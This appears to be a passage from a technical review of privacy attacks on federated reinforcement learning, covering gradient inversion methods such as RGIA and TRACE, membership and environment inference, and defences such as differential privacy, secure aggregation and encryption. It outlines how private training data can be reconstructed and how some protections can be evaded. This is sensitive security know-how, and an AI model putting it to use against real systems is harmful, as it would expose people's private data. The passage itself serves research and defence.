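He and Anle argue that this is realistic because someone attacking a hospital could estimate the distribution of its records from public datasets or a few past cases. In their threat model, however, the attacker knows part of the training data. Public records from another hospital would probably match that data less closely, and the experiments vary only the amount of prior data, not its source.

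Too little prior data can make the attack worse. When He and Anle estimated μ from 500 samples, the reconstructions were worse than without the state penalty. They suggest that the estimate was far from the true mean. That would be surprising if the samples were independent, because the average of 500 should typically be within about 5% of a standard deviation of the true mean for each number in the state. The samples may have been correlated, as neighbouring frames from a few games would be.

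The transition model showed a similar pattern in Walker2d. Training it on 500 samples nearly quadrupled the state error compared with leaving out the dynamics penalty. With 3,000 samples, the share of actions recovered rose from 77% to 88%, and training on the full million samples raised it only to 91%.

### The experiments

Each simulated federation had three agents, which uploaded gradients of their value networks. The agents used an actor-critic method for the tasks with image inputs, which were four Atari games and Car Racing. They used BCQ, which learns from a fixed dataset, for the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah and for FrozenLake, a small grid world. He and Anle divided each dataset at random among the agents.

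He and Anle compared RGIA with four attacks adapted from supervised learning: Deep Leakage from Gradients, GradInversion, GIFD and DFLeak. GIFD searches inside an image generator, and DFLeak adds detail from a model that restores photographs of faces. They do not explain how they adapted this face-restoration model to a robot's joint angles. RGIA uses a model of the environment, which none of the four attacks does in its original form, so its advantage may come as much from this extra information as from its method. They did not compare RGIA with the exact first-layer formula or the attack of Li and colleagues.

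RGIA reconstructed states and actions more accurately than the other attacks in Car Racing and on the simulated robots. On image tasks, reward errors were similar for all methods, with RGIA's slightly lower. The penalties should have reduced RGIA's reward errors much more, because the reward is one of the two ambiguous items. Every method did well in FrozenLake. He and Anle attribute this to the task being simple and deterministic, although elsewhere they describe its ice as slippery enough to make moves random.

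Their test of the state penalty's weight gives exact figures for two Atari games:

| Weight of state penalty | Pong, PSNR | Pong, actions recovered | Qbert, PSNR | Qbert, actions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 85% | 39.8 | 81% |
| 1 | 46.3 | 93% | 51.3 | 89% |
| 10 | 43.4 | 84% | 50.9 | 85% |

Even without the state penalty, the typical pixel error was about 1% of the brightness range. With a penalty weight of 1, it fell to about 0.5% in Pong and 0.3% in Qbert. Atari games have a largely fixed background, so the average frame contains much of any other frame. The penalty would probably help less with a camera that moves through different rooms.

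When the network has one output per action, an attacker can read the action from the last layer, as Li and colleagues did without error. RGIA instead searches for the action along with everything else, and it failed to recover some actions. For the simulated robots, whose actions are continuous, He and Anle report the share of actions recovered correctly but not how close a guess must be to count as correct.

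The reward penalty cut the average reward error in Pong from 0.33 to 0.08. He and Anle report that, without the penalty, 0.27% of reconstructed Pong rewards were outside the allowed range. The penalty acts only on rewards outside that range, so correcting so few could hardly reduce the average error this much unless they were extremely wrong. The 0.27 may be a fraction mislabeled as a percentage, in which case the correct figure is 27%.

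The evidence on next states is even weaker. He and Anle measure a "transition error", the squared distance between the reconstructed next state and the one f predicts. RGIA minimises this quantity during its search, so a low value shows only that the reconstruction agrees with the attacker's model. He and Anle don't report the distance from the true next state.

They also use pseudo-solutions to explain why Deep Leakage from Gradients, when reconstructing an image from the game Seaquest, left out the divers that the submarine should rescue. But a wrong reward or next state wouldn't remove divers from the current state. More likely, the convolutional network's gradient constrained those pixels poorly or the search stopped too early.

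### Whether repeated attacks agree

If a gradient has many solutions, searches from different random starts should end in different places. He and Anle therefore ran the attack from ten starting points per gradient, with and without the penalties, and measured the average distance between the reconstructed states:

| Task | Without penalties | With penalties | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.284 | 0.108 | 62% |
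| Seaquest | 0.264 | 0.118 | 55% |
| Ant | 0.134 | 0.108 | 19% |

He and Anle write that the penalties reduced this distance between reconstructions by more than 60%, but this is true only of Breakout. Closer agreement also doesn't show that the reconstructions are accurate, because the state penalty pulls every guess towards the same average and would bring the guesses together even if that average were wrong. He and Anle do plot an example in which the guesses cluster around the true state. But the test focuses on the current state, so it doesn't show whether the attack found the right reward and next state.

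### Larger batches

Averaging several transitions into one gradient made reconstruction much harder. The table gives the mismatch between the guessed and real gradients, and the mean squared error of the reconstructed states:

| Transitions in batch | Pong, mismatch | Pong, state error | Hopper, mismatch | Hopper, state error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000083 | 0.000008 | 0.00000053 | 0.0000012 |
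| 3 | 0.000093 | 0.00027 | 0.00014 | 0.000036 |
| 5 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | 0.000076 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.0071 | 0.018 | 0.00012 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.00030 |

In Pong, batches of more than three transitions often produced images that were mostly noise. Larger batches reduced reconstruction quality less in Hopper, probably because its state has only 11 numbers, whereas an Atari frame at the usual 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056. Larger batches also took longer to reconstruct. One Pong transition took 44 seconds, and a batch of ten took six minutes.

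The mismatch column helps explain the failures. In Pong, the mismatch grew about 50,000-fold between one transition and ten, so the search was failing to find any batch that matched the gradient. If the only problem were that several batches produce the same gradient, RGIA would have found a close match with the wrong data. A better search might therefore succeed where RGIA did not.

*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search in federated learning generally. When an attacker divides a unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient, the result is a mixture of the inputs whose coefficients add up to 1. The point (3, −3) from the robot's batch of two therefore lies on the line through the two real states. Other units would give other points on that line, so the attacker could search along it instead of over the whole floor. The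 restriction weakens as the batch grows. With 12 or more Hopper transitions, the states generally span all 11 dimensions, so the method rules nothing out at the first layer.

He and Anle tested no batch larger than ten. DQN, the best-known deep version of Q-learning, was originally trained on batches of 32, and a policy-gradient agent can upload a gradient averaged over thousands of transitions. Their results show a serious risk for agents that upload gradients of single transitions or very small batches, but the risk at ordinary batch sizes remains uncertain.

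### What differential privacy guarantees

An agent can also add random noise to its gradient before uploading it. Differential privacy is a formal standard for how much such a procedure can reveal. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2026) gives the usual definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one data point, and any set of outcomes E,

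P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an outcome that has a 10% probability without someone's data has at most a 27% probability with it. With ε = 10, the limit on this increase is a factor of e^ε, or about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out very little.

The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one data point. *PrivORL* (2025) distinguishes between protecting a transition and protecting a whole trajectory, and federated methods can also protect an agent's entire contribution. Protecting single transitions may not be enough if many of them reveal the same fact, as when a robot's camera records the same bedroom for 100 steps. If each transition is protected with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the guarantee for all 100 together is ε = 10.

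This guarantee requires the amount of noise to match the sensitivity, which is the most that one data point can change the output. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that a neural network's gradient may have no natural limit on its length, so the usual solution is to clip it, which means shortening any gradient longer than a chosen length C to C.

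Clipping is especially important in value learning because the gradient is proportional to the prediction error, and a rare event such as a crash can produce an error 100 times larger than usual. If an ordinary transition changes one entry of the upload by 0.05 and a crash changes it by 5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would hide the ordinary transition but not the crash, whose change would be 50 standard deviations.

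*Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts a federated method to protect trajectories. In outline, it works like this:

1. It selects trajectories at random and computes a gradient from each one separately.
2. It clips each gradient to length C.
3. It averages the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of zC/m, where m is the expected number of trajectories and z sets the strength of the protection.

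Privacy loss also accumulates over rounds. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and clipping prevents any data point from changing an upload by more than 0.01. A standard formula gives each upload an ε of about 0.5 with δ = 0.00001. Adding up the losses over 200 rounds gives an ε of about 100, but a tighter calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 8 with the same δ.

To protect against a curious server, each agent must add noise to its gradients before uploading them. Noise that the server adds to the average can protect people from those who see only the global model, but the server already has the individual gradients. *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies the strict version of this requirement, in which only the user ever has access to the unprotected data.

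### The cost of noise in Hopper

He and Anle tested noise as a defence based on differential privacy. They added it to the value network's gradients during training and measured both the attack and the policy. The results for Gaussian noise in Hopper were:

| Noise variance | Return | Actions recovered | State error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.5 | 81% | 0.000001 |
| 0.0001 | 90.5 | 78% | 0.00012 |
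| 0.001 | 73.5 | 63% | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 35 | 10% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 2% | 0.29 |

The returns appear, from their size, to be scores on a scale where an expert policy earns about 100. No setting in the table both protects the data and preserves the policy's performance. At a variance of 0.001, the policy lost almost a quarter of its return, but the attacker still recovered 63% of the actions. Increasing the variance to 0.01 stopped most of the attack but left a return of only 35. Walker2d and HalfCheetah followed the same pattern.

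Laplace noise, which produces large values more often than Gaussian noise, gave similar results. The formula He and Anle give for matching its variance to that of the Gaussian noise would make the variance four times larger. Since the results are close, the formula may be a misprint that didn't affect the experiment.

He and Anle report no clipping and no value of ε, so the test measures resistance to one attack and gives no formal privacy guarantee. It may also overstate how much privacy reduces performance. With clipping, an agent that averages 1,000 trajectories can give each one the same protection in a single upload as an agent that averages ten, using noise with a hundredth of the standard deviation. The trade-off therefore depends on the batch size, which they don't report for this test.

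However, an attacker who prepares for noise might do better than RGIA. Chen and Liu report that their trained attack network remains effective when the gradients are inaccurate and doesn't need a copy of the model's parameters.

### Reading gradients in order

No independent group appears to have published a replication of RGIA. TRACE, the main later attack on reinforcement learning gradients, takes a different approach. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a curious server receives a separate gradient for every step, in order. TRACE can then use each gradient to supply the next state missing from the one before it. It reconstructs images and actions but not rewards.

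The attacker first trains a network of about 2.3 billion parameters on gradients from similar tasks where the images and actions are known. The network then reconstructs images from a sequence of private gradients, using the images it has already reconstructed to help with the next. Training took about 11 hours on six high-end processors, after which reconstructing each image took less than five milliseconds.

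Bhujel and colleagues trained TRACE on a simulated robot in 108 indoor scenes and tested it in 12 others. For agents that used PPO, TRACE recovered every action in the main test and reconstructed images with a PSNR of 18.8, or a typical pixel error of about 11%. Deep Leakage from Gradients reached a PSNR of 5.5, and the method of Geiping and colleagues reached 8.7. With a smaller version of TRACE, the PSNR rose from 12.9 for a single gradient to 18.7 for a sequence of eight and 20.3 for 64. This is good evidence that the order of the gradients leaks information. For agents that used A2C, sequences longer than eight helped little more.

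These images are much less accurate than RGIA's Atari frames, but the tasks aren't comparable. TRACE reconstructed views of rooms for which it had no prior data, whereas RGIA had prior data from the same game. Bhujel and colleagues cite He and Anle's work but did not test RGIA.

They also tested TRACE on gradients that the agent had averaged over several steps. A version trained on averages of four steps reconstructed the last image of each group with a PSNR of 17.0 and estimated the proportions of the five actions with about 31% less error than assuming they were equally common. With averages of eight steps, the PSNR fell to 16.0 and the reduction in error to about 12%. The groups remained in order, so the test doesn't cover agents that shuffle their transitions or train on them several times before uploading.

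Two defences that need little computation failed against TRACE. When a PPO agent sent only the largest 10% of its gradient's entries, or rounded each entry to 8 bits, TRACE still recovered 99.9% of the actions. Rounding to 8 bits worked better against RGIA in He and Anle's tests, where it raised the Hopper state error to 0.038. However, the return was 70.3 with rounding and 93.7 with encryption, which He and Anle say leaves performance unchanged. An attack that searches for an exact match may be more sensitive to rounding than one that has learned from many examples.

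The strongest defence against TRACE was DP-SGD, the standard training method that clips gradients and adds calibrated noise. With ε set to 10, 5 and 1, the attacker identified 21%, 21% and 18% of the PPO agent's actions, about the same as guessing at random among five actions. Even the weak formal guarantee at ε = 10 was enough to stop this attacker. However, Bhujel and colleagues trained the attacker only on undefended gradients, and an attacker trained on clipped and noisy gradients might recover more. They also did not measure whether the robot could still learn to navigate under DP-SGD.

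## How poisoning and reconstruction differ in goal, access and defence

The reconstruction attacks RGIA and TRACE do not affect the shared policy, so a federation may never notice them, whereas a poisoning attack must change the policy to succeed. The table compares the two families, and its last column covers attackers who work only from the shared policy and never see individual uploads.

| | False rewards or states | Forged updates | Gradient inversion | Inference from the policy |
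|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Worse or steered behaviour | Worse or steered behaviour | Private transitions | Facts about an agent's data or environment |
| Attacker controls | An agent's rewards or sensors | One or more agents' uploads | Nothing | Nothing |
| Must read | The current policy, to choose the best change | Nothing for random noise; other agents' updates for the strongest attacks | One agent's upload and the current network | The policy's actions |
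| Prior knowledge | Little or none | None, or the aggregation rule | Sample data, to find the reward and next state | Similar data or environments |
| Acts or observes | Acts | Acts | Observes | Observes |
| Trace left | Lower return | Lower return, sometimes an odd upload | None in training | None in training |
| Measure of success | Fall in return, or share of target actions | Fall in return | Error in states and rewards, share of actions recovered | Share of correct inferences |

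### Write access and read access

A poisoner needs write access, meaning a way to change what at least one participant contributes. Poisoning harms the policy's integrity, because the policy no longer does what the honest agents trained it to do. Reconstruction needs read access to an individual agent's update. It harms confidentiality, and training can carry on normally.

A poisoner can check its success by running the next global policy, but someone who reconstructs data can check only that it matches the gradient, which pseudo-solutions also do. A federation that discovers poisoning can return to an earlier model and retrain, but it can't take back a copied gradient. The attacker can keep the copy and try reconstruction again when better methods appear.

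Many attackers benefit from both kinds of access. AdAMInG, for example, uses the broadcast model to work out what to forge. The Normalized attack of Fang and colleagues did about a third less damage to FedPG-BR in CartPole when the attacker couldn't read the honest agents' updates. Keeping updates secret can therefore help against poisoning too.

### When a member or the server is the reader

In the scheme of Ma and colleagues, a member has access to the others' work only through the broadcast model. It can still subtract its own share to obtain the other agent's gradient in a federation of two, or the sum of the others' gradients in a larger one.

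A sum of a few gradients can still reveal the states behind it. The experiments by He and Anle used three agents. If the server takes a plain average and applies a known step size, each agent can calculate the sum of the other two gradients from two successive global models. If each gradient comes from one transition, that sum is equivalent to the gradient of a batch of two. RGIA reconstructed Hopper states almost exactly even from batches of three, so an agent could probably recover the other agents' states without access to the server, though it wouldn't know which state came from which agent. He and Anle didn't test this.

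Robust aggregation rules usually prevent exact subtraction, but Krum, a popular one from Blanchard and colleagues, makes the leak worse. It selects the upload closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the selected upload as the next global update, so every member receives one agent's contribution intact, though without the agent's name.

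A dishonest server can carry out both poisoning and reconstruction. It can read every upload, and according to Kasyap and colleagues it could also corrupt the result by giving some agents too much weight, dropping or altering honest updates, or favouring malicious agents with which it colludes. It can also tamper with the model to help it reconstruct private data, as in the attack by Diana and colleagues.

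Removing the server, as DecByzPG does, doesn't solve the privacy problem, because every member then receives all the others' gradients.

### What a finished policy reveals

An attacker may also learn about the private environment a policy was trained in by watching how the policy acts. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, trained an agent to reach a goal on a map with obstacles. When they removed the obstacles, the agent still took its old route around them. It had memorised the map, so its actions showed where the obstacles had been.

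Pan and colleagues turned this into an attack on policies that navigate by measuring distances in eight directions. The attacker can ask the policy what it would do in any state, and knows the possible states and actions, the reward function and some rules of building design, such as walls being one cell thick. It then searches for the floor plan:

1. It generates random floor plans that follow the rules.
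2. It finds the best policy for each plan and counts how often that policy acts like the target policy.
3. It keeps the plans with the highest counts, combines pairs of them and changes a few cells at random.
4. It repeats the comparison with the new plans.

Across 20 floor plans of 7 by 7 cells, the search correctly classified 95.8% of cells as free or blocked when the target was a policy-gradient agent, which revealed the probability of every action. The figure was 89.6% for DQN agents, which revealed only the action they chose. Random search took slightly longer and correctly classified 69% of cells for policy-gradient agents and 61% for DQN agents.

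A second attack identifies which of several known environments a policy was trained in. The attacker trains its own policies in each candidate environment, records how well each policy performs in all of them, and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier picked the right one of six Hopper designs 81% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing, and the right one of five road surfaces 94% of the time, compared with 20%.

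Members of a federation have better access than this attacker because they hold the policy's parameters, but a policy trained in many environments may reveal less about any one of them. Pan and colleagues expect policies that generalise well to be harder to attack, though they didn't test this.

A policy that one agent trained alone is a more promising target for reconstruction, and some defences against poisoning involve sharing such policies. In ComA-FedRL, for example, agents test one another's policies. If a policy has memorised its training environment, the agent testing it could try Pan and colleagues' attack on it.

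The policy ensemble of Fang and colleagues has a similar drawback, because its voting guarantee holds against many attackers only if the groups are very small. In a group of two, each member can work out the other's upload by subtraction. In a group of one, the agent's policy goes to the entire federation as part of the ensemble.

### Was this trajectory in the training data?

Membership inference has the narrower goal of determining whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if a hospital's agent was trained on a patient's trajectory, the patient was probably treated there.

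Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked policies trained with BCQ on fixed datasets. Their attacker sees only trajectories that the finished policy generates. It trains its own policies on known data, then trains a classifier to recognise whether a training trajectory and a generated trajectory belong to the same policy. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same state, and the classifier receives only their actions.

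In simulated robot tasks, the classifier's accuracy exceeded 84% for single trajectories and 97% for groups of trajectories, and it was higher for longer trajectories. Accuracy fell when Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the classifier on actions drawn at random from the whole dataset, which suggests that much of the information is in the order of the actions.

These figures may overstate what the attacker learns about one trajectory. If the trajectories outside the training data came from a different data-collecting policy, the classifier could succeed by telling the policies apart. *TrajDeleter* (2024), which studies how to make trained agents forget trajectories, gives another reason for caution, because it found very little difference in loss between trajectories that an agent had trained on and others.

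Membership inference is well established in supervised federated learning. *United We Defend* (2026) describes attacks that compare a single record's gradients across rounds or track changes in its loss. According to *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024), both the server and participants can carry out membership inference.

No published work appears to demonstrate membership inference or environment inference against FRL. The evidence for these attacks comes from studies of non-federated reinforcement learning and of federated learning that doesn't involve reinforcement learning.

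A federated version seems feasible, because members receive successive global models and can compare them. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly compares a language model's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning to infer which prompts were in the training set. In a federation, each change to the model combines many agents' data, so the trace of any one trajectory would probably be weaker.

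An attacker who can read individual uploads can test for a suspected transition more directly, by computing its gradient and checking whether the upload contains it. Even a perfect match to a value gradient would confirm only the state, action and target.

### Hiding individual updates with masks

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate the sum of the uploads without seeing any individual upload. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) credits Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) with the first such protocol for federated learning. In a simplified version, every pair of agents agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One agent adds the mask to its upload and the other subtracts it from its own.

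Suppose three warehouse robots have gradients of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, which they write as 20, 25 and 30. All arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 1,001 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 999.

| Robot | Gradient | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +612 and +175 | 807 |
| B | 25 | −612 and +880 | 293 |
| C | 30 | −175 and −880 | 975 |
| Sum | 75 | 0 | 2,075, which wraps to 75 |

The server divides 75 by three and gets the correct average gradient, 0.25. Each upload alone looks like a random number between 0 and 999, so it reveals nothing about the robot's gradient. If a robot disconnects partway through, the masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols need extra steps to handle dropouts.

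Secure aggregation still reveals the sum of the gradients to the server. If the three robots each upload the gradient of a single transition, the sum is equivalent to the gradient of a batch of three, which RGIA could invert in Hopper. Secure aggregation therefore gives little protection to a few agents that use very small batches.

The server can learn more from sums over several rounds. If robot C is absent from the next round and the sum drops to 45, the server can guess that C's gradient was about 30, provided the other two have changed little. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo cite work by So and colleagues showing that a server can infer private data from sums over many rounds unless it selects participants carefully.

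A malicious server can also send different models to different agents, an attack that Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo attribute to Pasquini and colleagues. If agents A and B receive networks designed to produce zero gradients, the sum of all three agents' gradients is just agent C's gradient. In one remedy, each agent reports a hash, a short fingerprint of the model it received, and the protocol excludes agents whose hash differs from the majority's.

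### Why masks get in the way of robust aggregation

If robot C forges a gradient of −500, the same masks turn it into an upload of 445, which looks as random as the honest 975. The sum wraps to 545, which represents −455, so the server might suspect an attack but can't tell which robot is responsible.

A server can't take the median of these masked numbers, or measure distances between them as FedPG-BR does. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) explains that almost all privacy mechanisms support only linear operations such as addition, whereas robust rules are often non-linear.

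Even revealing only the distances between uploads would violate the strictest definition of privacy. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) requires that neither the server nor a limited group of colluding participants learns anything about another participant's gradient, including which other gradients are closest to it.

### Homomorphic encryption depends on who holds the key

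Homomorphic encryption is another way to add hidden numbers. Agents encrypt their uploads, the server combines the encrypted values, and whoever holds the private key decrypts the total. That key may also decrypt individual uploads.

In *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2025), hospitals encrypt their model parameters, but the server holds the private key. The encryption protects the parameters from anyone who intercepts them, but the hospitals still have to trust the server not to decrypt each hospital's parameters individually.

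He and Anle contradict themselves on whether encryption stops RGIA. In the main text, they call it insufficient for a perfect defence, but in the appendix they conclude that it defends effectively without reducing the policy's performance. Their measurements support the appendix. With encryption, the error in reconstructed Hopper states was 0.79, more than twice the error under the strongest noise they tested.

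In this test, the agents encrypted the gradients of their value networks before uploading them. He and Anle say only that the scheme is lightweight and uses additive operations, and that they chose it to simplify the experiment. They don't state who held the key. RGIA predictably failed when it treated the encrypted numbers as gradients. The test doesn't cover an attacker who has the key.

The missing detail matters because their threat model gives the attacker access to the server. If the key is stored there, the attacker may be able to decrypt the gradients and run RGIA as usual. If the agents share a key, one dishonest agent could pass it to the server. He and Anle also object that homomorphic encryption is slow, but report no running times for their own scheme.

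### Proving that a hidden update is small

Recent systems try to provide privacy and robustness together. Some, such as *ByzSFL* (2025) and Armadillo, use zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a statement about its update without revealing the update.

In Armadillo, each agent encrypts its update and proves that the update's length and largest entry are within set limits. A committee of agents then helps the server decrypt only the sum of the updates. The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, although it may try to learn individual updates and may collude with some agents.

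In simulations with 1,000 agents, one aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, so 200 rounds would add two to three hours to training. An earlier system with similar guarantees needed at least 203 to 341 seconds per aggregation. Each agent's own computation took about one second for 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for 16,000, which was roughly the largest size tested. Many small control policies would be no larger than that.

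Two other design choices fit FRL less well. The committee has 512 members in the standard configuration, far more than the whole federation in most FRL experiments. The system also stores each parameter of an update as one of only 13 whole numbers, from −6 to 6, so that the total for up to 5,000 agents stays within range. When He and Anle rounded gradients to 4 bits, which allows 16 values, the return in Hopper was 63% lower than with encryption. A federation of 100 agents could use a wider range of about −300 to 300.

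Limits on gradient length also provide only partial protection against poisoning. If the limit is twice the length of an honest gradient, three of ten agents can reverse and double their gradients without failing the check, which slows learning to a tenth of normal speed. A tighter limit would help, but it might also exclude useful updates, because honest gradients in reinforcement learning can vary greatly in length. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo describe such limits as a practical first line of defence, but acknowledge that sophisticated attacks can get past them.

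### Running robust rules on hidden updates

Kasyap and colleagues' system, PRoVeFL, can run full robust rules by dividing the work between two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest. Agents multiply their encrypted updates by a shared secret number r, and the servers decrypt only the comparisons that the rule needs, which for Krum are distances between updates. Multiplying by r scales all the distances equally, so their order doesn't change and Krum selects the same update as it would without r. The servers also check proofs of one another's calculations and stop if a proof fails.

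Kasyap and colleagues tested robustness on image classification, not reinforcement learning. Without an attack, accuracy was about 90%, and it fell only slightly when 40% of participants were malicious. For a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers, the communication costs in gigabytes were:

| Participants | Krum | Trimmed mean | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 3.22 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
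| 100 | 13.03 | 2.26 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 26.18 | 5.92 | 0.53 |

The overhead is modest for ten participants, a common size in FRL experiments, but Krum's grows quickly with more participants because it compares every pair of updates. The table's figure for Krum at 200 participants may be too low. Doubling the number of participants roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which would bring the figure to about 52 gigabytes, not 26.

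FLTrust requires less computation because it compares each update with a single trusted update that the servers compute from clean data. In FRL, the servers would need their own trustworthy trajectories, much as the server in FedPG-BR does.

Encryption doesn't remove the privacy problem with Krum, because Krum still outputs one participant's update. The trimmed-mean version appears to have a different weakness. The servers decrypt the differences between updates, each multiplied by the same number, r. Suppose three agents' values for one parameter are 4, 1 and 6, and r is 10. The servers see 30 for the first value minus the second, and 20 for the third minus the first. A server that colludes with the first two agents knows that their values differ by 3, so it can work out that r is 10 and that the third agent's value is 6. Kasyap and colleagues state that updates stay private unless all the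 servers collude, but the steps they list for the trimmed mean don't seem to prevent this attack.

*SLVR* (2025) keeps even the outcome of the robustness check secret. Several parties hold random-looking shares of each update and jointly compute a hidden number, which is 1 if the update passes and 0 if it fails. They multiply the update by this number before adding it to the total, so a rejected update contributes nothing and nobody learns who sent it. This protects honest agents with unusual data from exposure. But the federation can't identify and remove repeat attackers, and the history-based defences that Zheng and Chen tested would have no record to use.

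### Noise with a robust rule

If an agent adds noise to its update instead of encrypting it, the server can still read the update and apply any robust rule, but the noise makes forged updates harder to recognise. In Hopper, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 stopped most of RGIA's reconstruction. Noise at that level typically moves an upload of 400 parameters by a distance of 2. A filter has to tolerate this to avoid rejecting honest agents, so an attacker can move a forged update by a similar distance in a harmful direction.

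*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) combines differential privacy with a robust rule in FRL. Its agents control small electricity grids and train with a version of PPO. They share only an encoder, the part of the network that processes the state, and keep the final layers of the actor and critic local.

Keeping the final layers private withholds the gradients from which an attacker could most easily recover the action and the target. The first layer's gradients are still shared and can reveal the state, so protecting the state depends on the noise and on how much data each update combines. The agents also send the server their average reward and a score for how well they detect attacks. These figures reveal something about each grid, and a malicious agent could falsify them.
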